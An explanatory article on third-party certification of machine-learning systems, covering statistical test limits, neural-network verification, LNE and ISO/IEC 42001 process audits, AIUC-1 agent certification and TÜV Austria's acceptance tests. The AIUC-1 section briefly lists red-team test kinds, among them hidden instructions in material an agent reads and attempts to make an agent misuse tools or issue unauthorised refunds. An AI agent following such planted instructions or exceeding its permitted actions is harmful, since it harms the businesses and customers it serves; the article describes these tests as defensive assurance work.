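# Third-party certification of machine-learning systems: data audits, tests with false inputs and process standards

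## What a certificate claims and why a learned system cannot be fully verified

A certificate for a machine-learning system is a signed statement by an outside body that the system, or the way its maker built it, meets stated requirements. Such a system gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Machine-learning systems read medical scans, screen job applicants, match fingerprints and hold conversations, and the people who buy, regulate or are affected by them often want someone other than the seller to vouch for them. Inspection bodies have vouched for steam boilers since the nineteenth century, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI. The kinds of evidence they use are less suited to AI, because nobody can check a learned system on every input it may receive.

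### The vocabulary

The usual definitions come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. Conformity assessment is the broadest term and means any demonstration that a product, process, data set, person or organisation meets specified requirements. A first party is the maker or a consultant the maker hires and controls. A second party has a user's interest in the thing being assessed, and the term covers both purchasers and regulators who act for consumers. A third party is independent of the maker and has no user's interest.

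An audit is an examination against requirements set beforehand. Setting them beforehand matters a good deal in AI, where people use the word "audit" loosely. DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by four British regulators, applies it to anything from reading a company's governance documents to testing outputs or inspecting a model's inner workings. The regulators concede that without agreed standards an audit can offer "only advice", not assurance.

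In certification, a third party states that an object meets specified requirements. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent. A chatbot can therefore be certified but not accredited. Every certificate has a scope, and for AI systems the important part of it is the application domain, the stated range of conditions and inputs for which the certificate holds. Certifiers keep a certificate valid through repeated checks, called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw it. ISO/IEC cautions that the assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

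Much confusion about certificates comes from not asking what has been certified. The International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021) lists products, processes, systems and persons. "Systems" here means management systems, so in effect organisations. (The forum closed at the start of 2026, and its successor is Global Accreditation Cooperation.) A product certificate covers a particular product, ideally a particular version of it. A process certificate covers a way of working and rests on a process standard, which sets requirements for how people design, code, test and maintain a system. An organisation's certificate usually rests on a management-system standard, which covers how the organisation sets policy, assigns responsibility and handles risk. A firm can meet the best-known of these, ISO 9001 for quality management, and still sell a poor product.

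Certificates for persons matter in AI mainly because people have to do the audits. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), a chapter of a US Commerce Department report, found too few qualified auditors and described the first schemes to certify them. ForHumanity, a non-profit that provides AI audits, wanted certified auditors to be liable for false assurance. Others doubted that formal independence rules would help much, since whoever pays auditors can gain undue influence over them. Strict credential requirements would also reduce the already short supply of auditors.

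### What "learned" means

In ordinary software, a programmer writes explicit rules, such as one that advises a turn when another aircraft comes within a certain number of feet. A reviewer can find that rule in the code and object to it. A neural network has no such rule in its code, only layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by stored weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed function. A very common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples.

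The code that runs a trained network is a few lines of arithmetic, and it would look the same whatever the network had learned. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examines 45 small networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. All 45 have the same layout, with 300 ReLU units each, so the same code can run any of them. Reading that code does not reveal when a network will tell an aircraft to turn, because that depends on the network's roughly 13,000 weights. Katz and colleagues call manual reasoning about large networks impossible.

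An auditor therefore lacks the most direct kind of evidence. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022), written for Germany's federal information-security office, the association of the TÜV inspection companies and a Fraunhofer research institute, describes two further problems. The system's behaviour depends on its training data, so mistakes or deliberate manipulation in the data affect the system without leaving a trace in the code. There are also too many possible inputs to test them all. Even a black-and-white icon of 20 by 20 pixels has 2^400 possible versions, a 121-digit number.

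### How far testing goes

A tester who can't try everything can try a sample and calculate exactly how much it proves if no failures appear.

Suppose the system fails on any one input with probability p, and the tester draws n inputs independently from real use. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a run this clean would happen only one time in twenty:

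(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies to chatbots. With zero failures, the paper's two-sided formula gives an upper limit of 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n when α/2 is 0.05.

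If a system passes 30,000 tests without a failure, a certifier can state with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If one test fails, the certifier needs about 47,000 tests to make the same claim. For many applications, this claim is useful and the amount of testing is manageable. A certifier such as TÜV Austria can use this reasoning to build a statistical acceptance test for a single application.

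Testing becomes impractical for systems that must almost never fail. Civil aviation uses a figure of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The rule of three applies to hours as well as to test cases, so supporting that figure takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. Running day and night, one system would need about 342,000 years, and ten thousand systems would need about 34 years. The software could not change during that time, because any change would reset the count to zero.

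Two papers from 1993 made this point about ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such rates in a practical amount of time. They also ruled out the obvious workaround, which is to run several separately written versions and take a vote on their outputs. The calculated reliability is high enough only if the versions fail independently, and showing that by experiment takes as long as testing the whole system.

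*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, considers an assessor who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate (formally, a flat prior). For this assessor, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore give only a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand, a period far short of a billion hours.

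All of this assumes that the test inputs resemble real use, and for learned systems this is often the weakest assumption. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one language model's answers to one fixed prompt at two "temperatures" (the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words). They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A clean result at 0.7 would therefore have been weak evidence of safety at 1.0.

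Nazeri and colleagues introduce a method that searches for harmful answers and adds up their exact probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the harm rate for that prompt. A certifier can use a lower bound to refuse a certificate but needs an upper bound to grant one, and for that Nazeri and colleagues still have only sampling.

### What proof can do

Mathematical proof seems the natural remedy, since a proof covers infinitely many inputs at once. For neural networks, the question is typically whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden output. A program called a verifier either finds such an input (a counterexample) or proves that none exists.

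Katz and colleagues did this for ACAS Xu. They proved, for instance, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does when it is close and on a collision course. They also proved some robustness properties: small changes to certain inputs leave the advice unchanged.

ReLU units make verification difficult. Each unit is either on or off, and within any one on-off pattern the network is plain linear algebra. But n units have up to 2^n patterns, which for 300 units is about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Reluplex* avoids checking most of them by letting units temporarily violate the ReLU rule, repairing violations as it goes, and splitting into on and off cases only when stuck. This does not always work. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are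 easy to check once found, but nobody knows a method for finding them that is fast in every case.

Worst cases aside, progress has been quick. The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and a few never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers settled all 186 of them with a limit of 116 seconds each. Across the main track the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases. Its results on five of the problem sets show how uneven the field is:

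| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

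The networks in the competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Size still limits verification to some extent, even though the last row shows 18 proofs for VGG-16. Those proofs concern bounded pixel changes to individual photographs, sometimes to a single pixel, and each covers only a small neighbourhood around one picture. No verifier in the competition proved any robustness property for the three traffic-sign networks, although one of them classifies German traffic signs with 96% accuracy.

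Developers can train networks so that their properties are easier to prove, but this lowers accuracy. One classifier in the competition gets 84% of its test images right, and a verifier could prove 66% robust to a very slight change in the pixels. For a network of the same design with a larger permitted change, the figures fall to 57% and 35%.

Verifiers, like other software, have bugs. Eight of the 13 entries gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. The oddest result was on the vision transformers, where a tool that came tenth overall reported proofs for all 200 cases and the winner for only 123. That may be a real advance, but the problem set is a poor test of that because its designers had filtered out nearly all the cases with findable counterexamples. They warn that it may therefore miss verifiers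 that "prove" false things. The organisers' long-term solution is to require each verifier to output a proof that another program can check. Until then, a certifier who relies on a verifier needs some reason to trust it.

Even if computing power solved all of that, a larger gap would remain, because a proof needs a precise statement of what to prove. A rule such as "never report clear of conflict when the intruder is within this distance" is precise enough, but "recognise pedestrians" is not, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. If somebody could, there would be little need for a learned system. Verifiers of image classifiers settle for proving robustness, which is a weak substitute because a classifier that answered "cat" to every picture would be perfectly robust.

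The gap is even wider for language. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no adequate mathematical model yet exists for the space of word sequences and the changes that preserve their meaning. The sentence classifiers in the table rely on a substitute. One of them detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, the designers draw a box around the numbers for several paraphrases, and the verifier proves that a small network gives every point in the box the same classification. The proof is sound for the box, but it is a matter of judgement whether the box contains what a person would count as the same question. The proof also does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

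Work on language models themselves has begun on a small scale. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to certify the next word that GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, would produce under very small disturbances of its internal representation of the input. At one tested size of disturbance, it succeeded for 40% of 50 samples. A looser safety margin raised this to 54% but let through some false certificates. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. But the properties people most want proved, such as "never gives harmful advice", have no formula. Nazeri and colleagues acknowledge this and define harm as whatever a chosen judge, human or automated, marks as harmful, so any guarantee depends on the quality of the judge.

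### Three kinds of partial evidence

Certifiers have fallen back on three substitutes, usually in some mixture.

A training-data audit checks where the data came from, how people selected and labelled it, and whether it fits the intended use. It could show that the maker was entitled to use the data and that the system could have learned the right thing from it, but not that the system did so.

Input probing means feeding the system chosen inputs, including false, altered or invented ones, and judging it by its outputs. It could show how the system behaves on the inputs tried and how well it resists the tricks the tester thought of. It doesn't by itself give a failure rate, because the rule of three requires inputs drawn from real use, and deliberate fakes are not. How much a tester can find also depends on access, which ranges from outputs alone to the model's internals.

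Conforming to a process standard could show that the developers worked in ways that tend to prevent or catch mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini considered arguments from good engineering practice in 1993 and found no way to use them to support a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion hours.

The three are not equally easy to check. Berghoff and colleagues scored how auditable different aspects of AI systems were, acknowledging that they relied on experience and intuition. Record-keeping and risk management scored highest, with performance partly in the same range. Safety, security, robustness and interpretability scored lowest. An auditor in 2022 could therefore check a developer's paperwork with some confidence, but had much less basis for judging what the system would do.

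## Certifying how a company builds AI: France's LNE, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

Several certifiers base their schemes mainly on a developer's records, which are the easiest part to audit. France has had one such scheme since 2021, following a proposal for something rather different.

### The Villani report

In 2018 Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, gave the French government a report on AI strategy. Its ethics chapter, AI for Humanity's *What are the Ethics of AI?*, proposes a body of experts who would audit the documents behind algorithms and databases and run any tests they thought necessary.

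Villani's team had legal disputes in mind. Someone who suspects that an algorithm discriminates can observe its effects from outside, but those observations alone often won't count as proof. The company can refuse to open its files because they contain trade secrets or other people's personal data. Official experts could see the confidential material and produce an audit that carries weight in legal proceedings. Regulators and the Defender of Rights, the French ombudsman, could call on them during an investigation.

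The team thought that reading source code was not always necessary, useful or even possible. Auditors could instead submit false input data or invent large numbers of users. To check a recruitment website for sex discrimination, they would submit very many CVs from men and women with the same career paths, then compare the interviews and average salaries offered to each group. Since the careers match, a gap would suggest that sex was the cause. The team also wanted the CVs to be representative of the site's real users. Otherwise, auditors could detect discrimination but not measure how much of it real applicants face. The state could force the provider to open an interface for such tests.

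In AI for Humanity's *Developing public appraisal of AI*, Villani's team argued that associations and journalists should be able to audit AI too. Their model was ProPublica, an American news organisation with five full-time experts on the subject, and they doubted that any French association or newsroom had similar resources.

According to ActuIA, a French AI magazine, Villani's report also proposed recognising the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), the state's measurement and testing laboratory, as "the competent authority for the evaluation of artificial intelligence". LNE was a natural candidate because it had been testing AI systems since 2008. By 2021 it had carried out more than 950 evaluations, on systems ranging from translation software to farm robots.

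### LNE's process certificate

The certificate that LNE launched in 2021 has little in common with Villani's body of experts. Companies apply for it voluntarily, and the auditors examine how each company works instead of testing its systems with false CVs.

*AI Processes Certification*, a set of slides by Delaborde, the head of LNE's AI-evaluation department, explains why LNE chose to certify processes rather than products or people. Delaborde lists three obstacles to certifying products: differences between sectors, the cost of testing and the test methods themselves. Process requirements avoid most of these obstacles because a bank and a robot maker can both follow them.

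A working group began drafting the requirements in September 2020 and met seven times. Its members included Orange, Thales, Michelin and several smaller firms. LNE also held a public consultation and ran mock audits before the first real ones in September 2021. The first certificate went to Axionable, a consultancy with 50 employees in Paris and Montreal. Buyers may want to know that Axionable had been a member of the working group, although companies commonly help write the standards they will have to meet.

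Guillaume Avrin, then head of AI evaluation at LNE, told ActuIA that the group had written its requirements as results to achieve and let the company choose how to achieve them. But the magazine's report on Axionable describes LNE as checking "the way things are done, not the results obtained". The two descriptions are compatible because the required results are results of the development process, such as representative training data. LNE does not set a level of accuracy that the finished system must reach.

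The requirements cover four processes:

| Process | What the company has to do | Examples of what auditors look for |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Turn a customer's need into specifications | Acceptance criteria agreed with the customer; a first risk analysis |
| Development | Build a version that is ready for evaluation | Data-quality checks; control of overfitting; archived models; a stated operating domain |
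| Evaluation | Check the system against the specifications before deployment | A written test protocol; separate people for development and evaluation; tests in real operating conditions |
| Maintenance | Keep the system within the specifications afterwards | Control of any further learning; a channel for users' feedback |

For example, the data-quality requirement obliges a company to check whether its training and test data are representative, free of duplicates, well labelled and traceable, and to control how it finds and handles missing or wrong entries. Avrin said a developer can check representativeness by listing the conditions of use and the factors that affect performance, such as weather, light and temperature, and then calculating how much of that range the data cover.

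Suppose a company makes a camera that stops a digger when somebody walks too close. If the company distinguishes three levels of light, four kinds of weather and two distances, there are 24 combinations. A data set with enough pictures for 18 of them has a coverage rate of 75%. The company can then collect more pictures, generate some artificially or exclude the missing conditions from the operating domain. To check the labels, it can have several people label the same pictures and measure how often they agree. An auditor would expect to find the list of factors, the coverage figures and a record of what the company did about the gaps. The company still chooses the factors itself, so the coverage rate will not reflect any it overlooked, such as dust on the lens.

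LNE audits a company in two stages, first examining the application and then sending auditors to the site, where they note any failures to meet the requirements. LNE assesses how the company has dealt with each failure, and a committee makes the final decision. Follow-up audits come after 12 and 24 months, and the company must renew the certificate after three years.

LNE's page *Certification of processes for AI* presents three clients: Axionable, the road builder Colas and the DataLab of the bank Crédit Agricole.

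### ISO/IEC 42001

LNE also certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI, and recommends taking the two certificates together. The ISO standard is less closely tied to any particular product. It sets requirements for how organisations of any size, including those that only use AI built by others, establish, run and keep improving a system for managing AI. agrifoodTEF's *Certification of Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) of ISO/IEC 42001*, a service description from a European network of test sites for farming technology, lists the main controls as risk management, AI impact assessment, management of a system's life cycle, performance optimisation and supplier management.

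The audit resembles the one for LNE's own certificate. According to LNE's *ISO 42001 certification*, the lead auditor first reads the organisation's documents to understand its situation and decide whether it is ready. The auditors then visit and review the management system in operation. Auditors of management systems generally sample some projects, trace their records and ask staff whether they follow the procedures, so they can easily miss a badly run project outside the sample. A committee reviews the file before LNE decides, and the same three-year cycle follows, with an audit every year.

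The impact assessment is probably the clearest example of what the standard requires. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants would have to work out and record how the system could affect people. The document might identify the groups that the system is more likely to refuse wrongly, describe how a refusal harms them and name the person who handles complaints. An auditor can check that the assessment exists and that the bank followed its own procedure and updated the assessment after the system changed. The auditor does not rerun the loan decisions, and the standard sets no limit on wrong refusals.

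So the LNE requirement leads to figures about one data set, while the ISO requirement leads to a reasoned document about consequences. LNE's is closer to the system itself. A second person could use the data to show that a coverage rate is wrong, but it is much harder to show that an impact assessment is wrong rather than lacking in detail.

ISO/IEC 42006 is a standard for the certifiers themselves. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), an announcement by the Estonian standards body EVS, explains that it adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The additions mainly concern competence. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, auditors and technical experts need knowledge of AI, and certifiers have to manage their impartiality and conflicts of interest.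 The certification market opened before these rules were published. Sensiba, an American audit firm, notes that the US accreditation body ANAB accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier in September 2024, almost a year before the Estonian announcement.

LNE offers to help companies prepare for the ISO certificate that it issues. It explains the requirements and runs a "blank audit", a rehearsal that lets the client correct problems before the real one. Explaining a standard does not go as far as writing the client's procedures, but impartiality is still a concern because LNE earns money from the preparation and then judges the result.

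### Good process, bad system

A company can follow a good process and still produce a bad system. LNE concedes this in Delaborde's slides, which describe the process certificate as "not meant to certify the AI product itself", and as a guarantee that the company has designed it correctly.

LNE is less careful in its advertising. On its process certificate page, LNE tells developers that certification lets them "guarantee the performance of their algorithms or systems". On its ISO/IEC 42001 page, it credits the process certificate with "reliably demonstrating the levels of performance, robustness, ethics and explainability" of AI products. The scheme can't do that because it sets no performance threshold. Clients seem to interpret the certificate broadly too. The Colas manager whom LNE quotes speaks of having certified "our Infracare solution", which is a product.

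In his interview, Avrin gave a better account of what would justify trust in a product. When nobody can explain a system's decisions or prove them correct, he said, "only the experimental way remains", and confidence then depends directly on tests with representative data. He compared this to a driving test. An examiner passes a human driver after half an hour, but an autonomous vehicle has to cover several thousand kilometres. Avrin also wanted the evaluator's test data kept strictly apart from the developer's. LNE does such testing separately, and the process certificate does not depend on it.

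The certificate has some connection to performance. To get it, a company must test its system, document the results and keep the evaluators' role separate from the developers'. The scheme also includes a product sheet for customers, which lists the intended use, the operating domain and its limits, the measured performance and the risks. These requirements should catch some common failures, such as testing on the training data or ceasing to monitor a system once it is in use. But the company runs the tests itself and agrees the acceptance criteria with its customer. If they agree on 80% accuracy, a system that reaches 80% meets its specification.

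An auditor who mainly reads records also depends on the company to keep them honestly. Delaborde cites the European approval of medical devices as a precedent for creating trust through processes. In that field, the French firm PIP sold breast implants with unapproved silicone while holding a certificate for its quality system.

LNE's page offers little evidence on whether certified companies build better systems. The three clients there report that the certificate reassured potential customers, helped them prepare for the EU's AI Act and gave them a competitive advantage. Crédit Agricole's managers add that the certified method lets them build trustworthy AI, and Axionable credited its audit with greater efficiency and lower risk, but neither company gave figures.

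A proper study would compare the failure rates of certified and uncertified systems that do the same job. The result would still be hard to interpret, because well-run companies are more likely to apply and to pass, so their systems could be better even if the audit changed nothing. The same problem affects comparisons of firms with and without older certificates, such as ISO 9001 or, for information security, ISO/IEC 27001. Following companies from before certification to some years after would help, as long as the researchers measured errors in the product rather than sales or survival, which would mostly show whether customers value the certificate.

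### AIUC-1: adding tests

AIUC-1 partly meets the objection, because outsiders also test the system. It covers AI agents, which pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, such as looking up a customer's record or issuing a refund. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by the AI security firm Mindgard.

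AIUC attached the July 2026 version of the standard to AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The version has 51 requirements in force. Most would look familiar to an ISO auditor or a security specialist: write a policy, name a responsible person, restrict access, keep logs. Six call for outside testing, which has to take place at least every three months. The testers

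- attack the agent with malicious inputs, including instructions hidden in material that it reads;
- look for harmful outputs, such as offensive content or high-risk advice;
- try to draw it outside its intended scope;
- check for hallucinations, meaning invented facts;
- try to make it misuse its tools, for instance to reach restricted data;
- probe any further risks that the company has put on its own list.

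AIUC's response gives an example of how the two kinds of evidence fit together, in which the risk is that an agent makes an unauthorised refund. As evidence of its controls, the company shows the settings that restrict which tools the agent can use, the limits on transactions and the logs of the agent's actions. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions. A process audit would have checked only the settings and the logs, and settings that look correct can fail when somebody phrases a request cleverly.

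The testing requirements specify little about how well an agent has to perform. *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, a copy of one requirement in myctrl.tools' online catalogue, lists a report of test results as the evidence. The company also has to record the testers' qualifications and independence, the scope of the tests and what it did about the findings. The requirement sets no maximum hallucination rate, so a buyer who wants to know how often the agent invents facts needs the test report as well as the certificate.

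Coverage is also uneven. One requirement concerns catastrophic misuse, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, but it lets a company "implement or document" guardrails, and none of the six testing requirements names this risk. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an assessment by the cybersecurity executive Zeltser, advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society requirements, because documentation alone can satisfy some of them.

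The number of tests can also sound more impressive than it is. KPMG (2026), announcing a certificate for its platform aIQ Capture, reported more than 900 technical tests covering hallucinations, prompt injection and other risks. If all 900 had been random draws from ordinary use and the platform had passed every one, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 1 in 300, with 95% confidence. If the tests were divided equally among five risks, the limit for each would be about 1 in 60. But attacks are not random draws from ordinary use, so the tests don't support even these limits. They are better evidence that the platform resists known attacks, which is useful to know about an agent with access to clients' files.

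Quarterly testing suits a product that changes often, though three months is a long time for such software. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a new model version, a changed prompt or an additional tool should trigger a new assessment of whatever it affects. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so he suggests asking for the latest quarterly results. He also recommends checking which agent, tools and model versions the auditors examined, because the vendor decides what to submit.

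### Who sells what

A company seeking an AIUC-1 certificate deals with at least two sellers, AIUC and an audit firm. According to Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, AIUC's team helps the client close gaps in its policies and technology, then runs the technical tests. The audit firm then examines the evidence, and AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman stresses that it only assesses and never advises. The British certifier BSI sells the same kind of audit, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, offers it alongside audits for ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2.

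AIUC itself is much less independent. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps clients prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates and, as Zeltser notes, sells the insurance for which the certificate qualifies them. AIUC is a separate company from its clients, but the term "third party" fits it only loosely, because by the time it tests an agent it has already helped the client fix that agent and has a reason to please the client, who may buy its insurance.

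Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that wanted good ratings paid the agencies that issued them. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives AIUC a reason to certify carefully, because it would bear losses on certified agents directly. This is a serious argument, and neither LNE nor an ISO certifier has a comparable stake in being right. But it applies only to agents that AIUC insures, and only to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself. It also leaves out harms for which nobody files a claim. For example, a job applicant may never learn that an agent wrongly screened them out.

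AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that reliance on a few assurance providers could become "a source of correlated false confidence". It also wrote that a provider's certificate does not show that a bank has configured the product properly for its own use.

### The pairing with SOC 2

In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The partners describe their offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 report, according to the Professions Cloud's guide for accounting firms, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

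A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls. According to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, these controls concern the security, availability and processing integrity of the company's systems, and the confidentiality and privacy of the data in them. Business customers in the United States often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. The report would show, for example, whether a supplier promptly removes the access of employees who leave. AIUC-1 complements it reasonably well by covering agent-specific risks, such as prompt injection, that SOC 2 does not cover.

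Some companies had already assembled such a set themselves. In May, Fieldguide, which sells AI software to auditors, added AIUC-1 certification to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 report (Fieldguide, 2026). In November, the accounting-software company BlackLine announced its own AIUC-1 certificate (Bramwell, 2026). Fieldguide, KPMG and BlackLine each presented themselves as the first in their category, which suggests that the certificate is most useful for marketing while few competitors have one.

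The AICPA's backing partly answers Zeltser's criticism that AIUC-1 rested on AIUC's authority alone. It does less to fix the incentives, since SOC 2 has a similar problem. Companies choose and pay the accountants who examine them, and the Journal of Accountancy has published warnings from accountants that promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports could reduce quality and objectivity. The SOC 2 criteria may also change soon. Ten days after news of the partnership, Umesh (2026) reported in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the AICPA had opened a consultation on revising them.

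## Certifying a single application: TÜV Austria's audit catalogue

TÜV Austria, an inspection company, certifies a single application for one stated use, and its scheme centres on a statistical test that the application has to pass. By contrast, LNE lets the company and its customer set the required accuracy, and AIUC-1 sets no maximum hallucination rate.

TÜV Austria began work on the scheme in 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presented the first catalogue of requirements. The catalogue covered only low-risk uses of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. These labels let a certifier count the model's errors. A research centre in Hagenberg joined in 2022, and a year later the partners founded a joint venture, TRUSTIFAI, to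 sell the audits.

In July 2026 TRUSTIFAI and TÜV Austria completed an inspection of a system that measures sediment wear on hydroelectric turbines, according to APA-OTS's *TRUSTIFAI und TÜV AUSTRIA schließen erfolgreiche KI-Inspektion für Global Hydro ab* (2026). TÜV Austria was still advertising the scheme that September in APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026).

### What the auditors examine

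Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe the current catalogue, which has three parts.

The requirements for secure software development cover what an auditor would ask of any software (trained developers, testing, patches, safe deployment), plus attacks specific to AI, such as extracting private information from a model. These requirements are only a baseline, and systems with serious security risks need a separate certificate, for instance under ISO/IEC 27001.

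The ethics and data privacy part of the catalogue first covers whether anyone should build the system, then accessibility, discrimination and the handling of personal data. Auditors often discuss where the data is processed and whether the system can identify or track people.

The functional requirements are the core of the catalogue. Their 13 sections follow a system from the first idea to its monitoring in use, and for each section Schweighofer and colleagues list mistakes that auditors have found. Some developers had used machine learning where a few simple rules would have been enough. Others had put frames from the same video into both the training and test data, or had tested on too few cases to conclude anything.

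According to TÜV Austria, an audit takes three to four months. The auditors review documents such as the model's specifications, interview staff to find out whether they follow the documented procedures, and inspect test reports, measurements and monitoring data. As at LNE, monitoring audits follow every year, and the certificate comes up for renewal after three years.

That list suggests that the developer runs at least some of the tests and the auditor checks them. The recorded mistakes also suggest this, since one is that developers skip the statistical test or do it wrongly. A buyer should therefore ask who drew the test cases.

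The certificate also has less formal standing than the name TÜV might suggest, because it is not part of an accredited scheme. Schweighofer and colleagues say that "certification" here means a statement of conformity with their own catalogue. Outsiders can't apply that catalogue themselves. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, wanted to run a trial certification of an open-source system that reads emotions from faces, but TÜV Austria had published only a summary of its catalogue. They instead used one from the Fraunhofer institutes, which they found thorough but cumbersome.

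### The acceptance test

*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) gives the reasoning behind the central test. Like Avrin at LNE, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms hold that only tests can show how well a learned system works, and that the test cases must be drawn at random from its intended use. They wanted the EU to make such a test the core of its conformity assessments. TÜV Austria, where Doms works, would stand to gain from this, but the statistics are standard.

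An example from Schweighofer and colleagues is a system that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts. The developer first defines the application domain, in three pieces:

- the use and setting, here parts from one type of machine at sites in Austria;
- the technical requirements for the input, such as the size and colour of the parts and the resolution of the photographs;
- a recipe for drawing cases at random, precise enough for a stranger to follow.

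The way the tester draws the sample can change the measured accuracy considerably. Suppose 80% of the parts are blue and 20% red, and the system gets 85% of the blue parts right but only 5% of the red ones. On a simple random sample, its accuracy is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 5% = 69%. On a sample with equal numbers of each colour, it is 45%. Both figures are correct, so a buyer needs to know how the tester drew the sample to interpret either one.

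Next, before any testing, the developer sets the metric and the threshold. The threshold should follow from the business case, the law and an analysis of the consequences of errors. TÜV Austria doesn't prescribe a figure, so a lenient risk analysis can still produce a lenient threshold, although the auditors review that analysis.

Nessler and colleagues want new test cases drawn after training has finished, with no information about them reaching the model or the engineers. They reject fixed test sets for certification because, once money depends on such a set, nobody can rule out that some of it has ended up in the training data.

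Leaks also happen by accident. Developers of a well-known pneumonia detector split 112,120 chest X-rays at random into training and validation sets. The X-rays came from only 30,805 patients, so many patients appeared in both sets, and the model could score well by recognising them. Its performance dropped when the developers kept each patient's X-rays in a single set.

What remains is arithmetic. Let the limit be 5% errors and the sample 1,000 parts. The tester starts by assuming that the system is not good enough, meaning that its true error rate p is 5% or more, and certifies only if the result would be very surprising on that assumption. For a system exactly at the limit, the chance of k errors or fewer is

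P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(1000, i) · 0.05^i · 0.95^(1000−i), summed from i = 0 to k.

If this chance is 5% or less, the system passes at 95% confidence.

| Errors in 1,000 | Observed rate | Chance of doing this well with a true rate of 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.0% | 0.1% | pass |
| 38 | 3.8% | 4.3% | pass |
| 39 | 3.9% | 6.0% | fail |
| 45 | 4.5% | 26% | fail |

The system in the last row fails even though its 4.5% error rate is under the limit, because a system with a true error rate of 5% would do this well by chance about one time in four. The developer can fix this by testing on a larger sample. If the error rate stayed at 4.5%, the system would pass with somewhat more than 5,000 cases. In a similar example from Schweighofer and colleagues, where the required accuracy is 90%, a system that gets 94% right fails on 100 cases and passes on 200.

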